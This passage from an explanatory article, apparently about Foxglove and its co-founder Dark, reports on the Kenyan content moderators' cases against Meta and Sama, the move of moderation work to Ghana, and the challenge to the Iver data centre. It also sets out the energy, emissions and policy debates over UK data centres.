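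Meta then sought to appeal to the Supreme Court. Nderi refused to suspend the moderators' case in the meantime, according to Mwananchi's *Kenyan judge declines to suspend case against Facebook*. Capital FM's *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry from Petitioners* (2026) reported that the court had postponed further rulings due in February 2026.

The most important recent ruling came in April, when the court, which had by then joined the two cases, summoned a Meta director, Laura O'Hanlon, for cross-examination on her sworn statement. The moderators dispute her evidence that Meta took no part in hiring or dismissing them, according to Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026). Witnesses for Sama must also appear. The court refused to dismiss Motaung's amended claim but did not set a hearing date. The dispute was still unresolved in November,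 four and a half years after he sued.

A separate group of 30 workers brought a claim against Meta and Sama in 2026 through a different lawyer. Their complaints include having to label footage from Meta's smart glasses to train AI. Some news reports treat the two groups' claims as one, but the 30 workers are not part of the case that Foxglove supports.

### Foxglove's role and the Tech Worker Justice Lab

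Mutemi and her colleagues run the Kenyan cases and argue them in court, while Foxglove helps with money, research and publicity. Lawyers who know Kenyan law therefore make the legal decisions, and a small Nairobi firm gets some support against a very rich opponent. The publicity mattered enough to the companies that, a month after Motaung filed his claim, their lawyers asked for an order to stop him speaking to the press, arguing that he might prejudice the case. Nothias writes that about 80 non-profits publicly supported him.

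Foxglove funds some of its work with tech workers through the Tech Worker Justice Lab, a programme that aims to make the industry fairer to them. Ford Foundation's *Core support for the Tech Worker Justice Lab* lists a grant of $400,000 for 2023 and 2024 to benefit Africa. The foundation approved $300,000 of this in October 2022 and the other $100,000 the following July. In October 2025 it approved another $460,000, which also supports a fellowship on labour in the digital age. That grant runs from January 2025 to December 2026, so it ends while the Kenyan moderators are still waiting for their trial. Long cases are awkward for an organisation that relies on two-year grants, especially against a company as rich as Meta, which can afford to wait.

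### Ghana and later disputes

Meta moved some of the moderation work to Accra, Ghana, and kept the new site secret for months. About 150 moderators worked there for Majorel, by then part of the French company Teleperformance. Some of them contacted Foxglove, which sent staff to interview them in early 2025 (Foxglove, *Meta has transplanted Facebook content moderation to Ghana*, 2025).

Dark described the situation in Ghana as "the worst conditions I have seen in six years" of working with moderators, in a statement quoted in Graphic Online's *Facebook facing lawsuits in Ghana over impact of extreme content on moderators*. She said basic pay was below the cost of living in Accra, which pushed people into overtime. She also told reporters that workers had to share rooms in company housing, according to eNCA's *Lawyers probe 'dire' conditions for Meta content moderators in Ghana*. Moderators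 complained that the people providing mental health care were not doctors and that managers had passed around their personal disclosures, according to a summary by the legal news digest Legalbrief.

Foxglove and a Ghanaian firm, Agency Seven Seven, began preparing two possible lawsuits, one over psychological harm and another for a moderator who said he had lost his contract after attempting suicide. No court has tested these allegations. Foxglove's 2026 job advertisement, *Co-Executive Director (parental leave cover)*, lists the organisation's main cases without mentioning a claim in Ghana, so Foxglove may not have filed one. Foxglove also says in the advertisement that it has helped workers and unions bring cases over union-busting at TikTok, Google and Amazon.

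### Dark's case for worker power

Dark sees organised workers as an internal check on technology companies. Moderators know what platforms require them to do, and she calls them the "key safety workers" on whom Meta's profits depend. If they can speak freely and act together, Meta has to listen because it cannot do without them. She argues that Facebook, Google, Amazon and Uber understand this and have spent years building cultures of fear and secrecy to slow unions down.

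Events in Nairobi expose a weakness in the argument, because Meta needs moderators but could replace these ones. Sama announced the end of its moderation work eight months after Motaung sued, and the people who replaced its staff had no part in his case. The court must decide whether Meta meant to punish the moderators, although Foxglove's advertisement already states as fact that they lost their jobs "for trying to form a union". But a contract that a company can end at short notice weakens workers even if nobody intends a reprisal. In April 2026 Sama announced 1,108 more redundancies in Nairobi after losing another Meta contract, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026).

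The best evidence in Dark's favor is the union that more than 150 moderators formed in May 2023. They had moderated content for Meta, OpenAI and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya* calls the union the first of its kind in Africa. An established Kenyan union helped them, so Foxglove can claim only part of the credit.

The Kenyan cases have achieved little lasting improvement in pay and conditions. In 2024 a former moderator wrote in Tech Policy Press that colleagues had scattered across the continent, "waiting to be paid". American moderators have done better. In 2020 Meta agreed to pay $52 million to more than 11,000 of them, about $4,700 each on average, and it improved conditions for some, according to Global Voices' *Lawsuit against Meta in Kenya paves the way for African countries* (2023). It did not extend the improvements to moderators abroad.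 The American case shows that a lawsuit can win concessions from Meta, but also that Meta may limit them to one country.

Dark wrote for Luminate that reining in the big companies was harder than challenging government algorithms, and she has never claimed that the courts would be enough. She also wants a mass movement, and political action to build support for breaking the companies up. The Kenyan cases support her view that litigation has limits, but politics has so far been unhelpful. Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, argues that Kenya's government wants outsourcing jobs so badly that it has in effect sided with Meta.

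Her article is about another case Foxglove supports, over posts that allegedly led to a killing in Ethiopia. The High Court accepted jurisdiction partly because Facebook's moderation centre was operating in Nairobi when the claimants filed. The work has since moved, so later claimants may not be able to make that argument.

Campaigners in Nairobi want new rules as well as compensation. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that The Oversight Lab, a human rights group, wants tighter regulation of the whole outsourcing industry. Such rules could protect workers who never join a lawsuit, but they could also give companies another reason to leave Kenya. Moderators in Nairobi would therefore be safer if Ghana adopted similar rules.

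## The legal challenge to the Buckinghamshire data centre

In December 2024 Dark made submissions to a public inquiry into a hyperscale data centre at Iver in Buckinghamshire. These very large buildings house servers for cloud computing and AI, and draw tens of megawatts of electricity or more. Dark wanted to know how much electricity and water this one would use, and who would hold the developers to their environmental promises. Global Action Plan, an environmental charity, joined her at the inquiry, and in summer 2025 Foxglove and the charity took the same questions to the High Court.

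### The site and the inquiry

The site, Woodlands Park, is a 22-hectare former landfill between the M25 and the River Colne. It lies in the green belt, the ring of protected countryside around London. In October 2023, ministers rejected a plan for three buildings and 147 megawatts (MW) there. The developers, Greystoke Land and Altrad UK, applied again in March 2024 with a smaller scheme of two buildings and 90 MW. Buckinghamshire Council refused it that June, and the developers appealed. In October, Angela Rayner, housing secretary in the new Labour government, took over the decision.

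The council opposed the appeal on green belt and landscape grounds. It agreed with the developers that planning conditions could deal with energy, according to the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *Appeal made by Greystoke Land and Altrad UK Limited* (2025). Dark later said that local people had turned down a "water and energy guzzling" warehouse. Some objectors had raised electricity, but it was not among the council's reasons, so she and Global Action Plan were pressing a point that the main parties had largely not argued over.

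In an article that week explaining the submissions, Foxglove said the developers had calculated the electricity needed to run the buildings but not the computers inside. It compared this to counting the fuel used to make a car and ignoring the fuel used to drive it. Foxglove also doubted the claim that the site would need no water for cooling, and complained that nothing would require the developers to deliver the environmental benefits they had promised.

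The inspector, S R G Baird, was satisfied with the developers' answers. They told him that air would cool the servers, so the site would use no more water than other commercial premises of its size. The company that planned to buy the site already had a grid connection, and the grid operator had found no reason to restrict it. Neither answer fully addressed Dark's point, because none of the permission's 49 conditions requires air cooling, and a grid operator checks whether the network can supply a building, not how much carbon dioxide the extra power generation will emit.

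### The approval and its error

Baird recommended approval in April 2025, and the housing minister Matthew Pennycook granted permission on Rayner's behalf on 9 July. It was the third hyperscale data centre in the green belt that Labour ministers had approved after taking over the decision, according to FTB Chambers' *Third Green Belt Hyperscale Data Centre Approved by Secretary of State*. Pennycook gave most weight to jobs, followed by the need for more data centres around Slough, which had an estimated shortfall of about 2,500 MW over five years. He also counted the scheme's "contribution to mitigating climate change" as a benefit, because of its solar panels, heat pumps and green building certificate.

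Ministers had also decided that the project did not need an environmental impact assessment (EIA). In an EIA, the developer reports on a project's likely significant effects, and the public can comment before anyone grants permission. Officials first "screen" a project to see whether it needs one. They may consider measures that would reduce the harm, but only if they have good reason to believe that the developer will carry them out. The council and ministers had also decided that the larger 2023 scheme did not need an EIA.

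In the screening decision for Woodlands, ministers ruled out significant harm to the climate partly because the developers had promised measures such as buying low-carbon energy. The permission did not require all of those measures. It required the green building certificate, and it required at least 10 per cent of the site's "regulated energy" to come from renewable or low-carbon sources. Regulated energy is a building-standards term for energy used for things such as heating, lighting and ventilation. It excludes the energy used by servers, which consume most of a data centre's electricity.

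Foxglove and Global Action Plan sued in August 2025. Leigh Day's *Legal challenge launched over government approval of Buckinghamshire hyperscale data centre* (2025) sets out their arguments. They said the law required an environmental impact assessment, that ministers had ignored the data centre's water use, electricity demand and emissions, and that it was irrational to credit it with climate benefits when its renewable energy commitments covered only a fraction of its power. Dark said the government had not replied to the letter they sent before filing.

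### The concession and the settlement

The government conceded the case on 19 January 2026, three days before the first hearing. According to the Press Association reporter Parke (2026), in *Government concedes it wrongly granted planning permission for Iver data centre*, the government's lawyers wrote that it had relied on measures that were not all secured and that it "no longer considers these could be secured". They called this a "serious logical error" and accepted that the court should quash the permission.

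A change in the law probably helped the campaigners. Pennycook had granted outline permission, which leaves the detailed design for the council to approve later, and the government had expected to secure the missing measures at that stage. The planning lawyer Tucker writes in *Data centres* that the government abandoned this position because of *CG Fry*, a case about what authorities can still demand after granting outline permission. The Supreme Court ruled on *CG Fry* in October 2025, two months after Foxglove sued.

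Greystoke continued to contest the claim without the government. Its barrister told the court that the claim rested on a "false premise" and asked the judge to throw it out. Sir Peter Lane allowed it to go to a full hearing on all grounds, according to Leigh Day's *Government admits to “serious error” as permission granted for legal case* (2026). Global Action Plan's *UK Government admits it was wrong to approve data centre* (2026) describes this as success on all grounds, but at that stage a judge decides only whether the arguments deserve a hearing.

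In April Greystoke accepted that a contract with the council must make its environmental measures binding, according to Foxglove's *Government concedes Woodlands data centre case!* The announcement gives no figure for how much of the servers' electricity the contract covers. Greystoke's concession meant that the court did not rule on the most far-reaching argument, that officials must count the emissions from running the servers when they decide whether a data centre needs an EIA.

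The project seems to be going ahead. In March the law firm Gowling WLG predicted that the court would quash the permission and that ministers would then almost certainly refuse the scheme. But in June Oliver Hayes, Global Action Plan's head of campaigns, told MPs that the Buckinghamshire data centre "is coming through". It is unclear whether a judge ever formally quashed the 2025 permission. The contract may help Greystoke, because once the measures are binding, officials have a sounder basis for deciding that the project needs no EIA. The campaigners got enforceable promises but apparently not the assessment they had sued for, and the residents got less than the campaigners did. In Global Action Plan's *Landmark data centre case sets precedent for binding environmental protections* (2026), Leigh Tugwood of the Iver Heath Residents' Association said that holding developers to their word was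 "the bare minimum" and called for a halt to new data centres.

### Whether the case set a precedent

Greystoke's concession set no legal precedent because no judge ruled on the issue, as was also the case when the Home Office withdrew its visa tool. Both organisations nonetheless say that the concession "establishes the precedent" that developers' environmental claims must be concrete and enforceable. Gowling WLG called the government's climbdown "a process failure, not a reversal of policy support".

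The challenge has had some practical influence, though. Gowling WLG now tells developers to assume that a hyperscale data centre needs an EIA unless they can clearly show otherwise, and to secure their environmental measures before the decision. Tucker gives similar advice about securing measures. Both write for developers, so they have no reason to favour Foxglove.

Planning authorities have been harder to convince. On 27 October 2026 Central Bedfordshire Council approved two data centre buildings at Houghton Regis, which Amazon is expected to occupy, without an EIA, according to Business Quarter's *Data centre planning faces emissions challenge* (2026). Foxglove is preparing a challenge over their greenhouse gas emissions, and the council stands by its decision. If that case reaches judgment, it could produce the ruling that the Woodlands case did not. Ministers have also continued to approve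 data centres. Tritax Big Box's *Planning consent secured for 107MW data centre* announced in July 2026 that the period for challenging the company's permission at Manor Farm in Slough had ended.

Foxglove and the Housing Assembly, a South African campaign group, are also appealing against a data centre that the American company Equinix plans in Cape Town. Hegarty (2026), in *Foxglove and housing campaigners appeal against Cape Town hyperscale data centre*, says that Equinix left large gaps in its planning information. Dark had made a similar complaint about the data centre at Iver.

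### Electricity and emissions

A 90 MW data centre running at full capacity all year would use 90 × 8,760 hours, or 788,400 megawatt-hours (MWh). The table divides this by 2.7 MWh, which the energy regulator Ofgem treated as a typical home's yearly use in 2024. Data centres rarely run at full capacity, so the second row assumes 80 per cent. The third row shows Global Action Plan's estimate for the inquiry.

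| Basis | Electricity per year | Equivalent homes |
|---|---|---|
| 90 MW, full capacity | 788,400 MWh | 292,000 |
| 90 MW at 80 per cent | 630,720 MWh | 233,600 |
| Global Action Plan, 2024 | about 96,000 MWh | 35,569 |

The campaigners' figure was about an eighth of the full-capacity total. They had based it on the developers' energy statement, which according to Foxglove left out the computers, so they probably understated their case badly. Even if the 10 per cent condition had applied to all 96,000 MWh, it would have covered only about 1 per cent of the site's electricity at full capacity.

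The emissions depend on which power stations meet the extra demand. British grid electricity produced about 125 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour on average in 2024. At that rate, Woodlands would emit just under 100,000 tonnes a year at full capacity. If gas plants supplied all the extra power, emissions would be roughly three times as high. Larger projects would emit far more. Google's planning documents for a data centre in Essex, quoted in a letter that Foxglove signed in February 2026, forecast a net increase of 568,727 tonnes a year.

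Foxglove's article on the inquiry also stated that a ChatGPT query needs about ten times the computing power of a Google search. That ratio was common in 2024 and usually referred to electricity, at about 3 watt-hours for a query and 0.3 for a search. In February 2025, however, the research group Epoch AI estimated that a typical ChatGPT query used about 0.3 watt-hours, and that June OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the average at 0.34. In August 2025 Google gave 0.24 for the median text prompt to its Gemini app. These figures are close to the earlier estimate for a search, although long reasoning tasks and AI agents use many times more. The case against Woodlands depends on the building's total demand, so the error does little to weaken it.

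### Jobs, bills and a cleaner grid

The government's case for Woodlands was mainly economic. Baird wrote that the scheme involved £1 billion of investment and was "at the very heart" of the government's plans for growth. Dark replied to the argument about jobs on the podcast Computer Says Maybe in August 2025, saying that data centres are server farms and may not employ even tens of people once built. That may be true of many data centres, but she offered no figures and did not show that it was true of Woodlands. The council had accepted the developers' job estimates at the inquiry.

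She also warned of "skyrocketing energy prices for people that live in that region". This is the weakest of her claims. Tone Langengen of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank that favours faster AI development, told Parliament's Environmental Audit Committee in July 2026 that Britain would not see local surges in the same way as the United States, because it has a national electricity price. Langengen argued that data centres could even lower bills by sharing the fixed costs of the grid, if they used power flexibly. Arka Chanda of the London School of Economics agreed that American-style increases were unlikely but expected some upward pressure on prices. A data centre takes one to two years to build and new generating capacity takes about three, so demand can grow faster than supply. Households across Britain, not only in Buckinghamshire, would then pay more.

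The Environmental Audit Committee's *Risks and opportunities to the sustainability of data centres in the UK* (2026) records the case that the trade association techUK made for the industry when it appeared before the committee in June. Its chief operating officer, Matt Evans, said that high British power prices already push operators to be efficient. He added that data centres help to finance renewable energy, and that contracts with them support about 60 per cent of the Moray West wind farm off Scotland. Hayes answered that Britain must already double its electricity supply to run heating and transport without fossil fuels. He thought it far-fetched that data centres could add a similar amount of demand without more gas. The committee's chair, Toby Perkins, said that a wind farm cuts emissions only if it replaces fossil fuels, which it does not do if new data centres take its output.

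Much of this disagreement is about how many data centres companies will build. Hayes cited applications for grid connections totalling 50 gigawatts (GW), slightly more than Britain's peak demand on a winter day, and said that 20 GW already had final investment decisions. Evans thought speculative applications inflated such totals and put the present market at 1.5 to 2 GW. Dame Dawn Childs, who runs one data centre company and sits on the board of another, said that power costs too much for anyone to build huge AI data centres in Britain. If Evans and Childs are right, data centres pose less of a threat to the climate than campaigners fear and will bring a smaller economic boom than ministers hope for. Chanda's team estimated that data centres could account for up to 8 per cent of British emissions in 2035, assuming that companies build about 20 GW and that gas supplies much of the extra power.

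Langengen also argued that people will use data centres wherever they are built, so it is better to build them where electricity is clean. By her figures, a data centre in Britain emits 43 per cent less than one in the United States and 31 per cent less than one in Germany. This is a good argument for any data centre that would otherwise go to a country with a dirtier grid, but it fails if the operator burns gas on site. The Labour MP Barry Gardiner told the same hearing that ministers had just approved a data centre in Bedfordshire that would run entirely on gas and emit 3 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year.

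### The dispute over national policy

On 5 February 2026, two weeks after the Woodlands hearing, Foxglove, Global Action Plan and four other groups wrote to the technology secretary, Liz Kendall. Since January, developers had been able to ask for ministers rather than councils to decide on their data centres under the planning system for nationally significant infrastructure. The government was drafting a policy statement to guide those decisions. In Foxglove's *Data centres National Policy Statement and environmental impact* (2026), the groups asked the government to require a full EIA for every data centre, covering the power its computers use, and to examine the combined effect of all the planned sites. They suggested exempting only data centres below about 0.5 to 1 MW.

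They also wanted developers to build or fund enough new renewable generation and storage to meet each site's entire demand in every hour. Operators can currently buy certificates for renewable power generated at other times, so a data centre running on gas on a windless night may count as green. Chanda told MPs that hourly matching cuts emissions much more effectively. But he also said it would be hard to supply a constant load through every season with wind, solar and batteries alone. Since the letter rules out nuclear power, the demand could amount to a ban for many sites.

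The two partners differ on whether to stop building data centres. Global Action Plan wants a moratorium until the government has worked out how many the country needs. Foxglove said in late August 2026 that any pause would be positive, but that ministers and councils could already refuse permission unless developers paid the full costs. The government had already ruled out "a blank cheque" for the technology companies and told developers to plan for clean electricity and careful use of water. Foxglove replied that it still saw "no sign" of the promised policy statement. Ministers were using the new route anyway, and on 4 December they issued a direction on a data centre campus in Norfolk, published as the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *Data Centre Campus, Longmarsh Green Energy, Norfolk* (2026).

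Dark was most visible early in this campaign, at the inquiry and when the claim began. Curling spoke for Foxglove on the concession and the settlement, and its advocacy director, Donald Campbell, signed the letter to Kendall.

### Dark on AI since 2025

Dark's fullest recent statement on AI is her *Computer Says Maybe* interview, a friendly one since the host, Alix Dunn, sits on Foxglove's board. She said she did not doubt "there is a role for AI and perhaps indeed big tech" in economic growth, but she complained that Labour treated the technology companies as a cure for all the country's problems and approved data centres to suit them. She mentioned that people had begun calling Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, the "Honourable member for Silicon Valley".

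As in her earlier comments on government algorithms, Dark accepted that the technology could be useful and asked who would benefit and who would lose out. This time she was concerned about energy and water use and about communities losing the power to refuse a development. She described the Woodlands case as a way of protecting natural resources "from big tech ultimately", and said it was also about whether local democracy was working as it should. She has made no known public statement on catastrophic risk from AI or on humans losing control of it.
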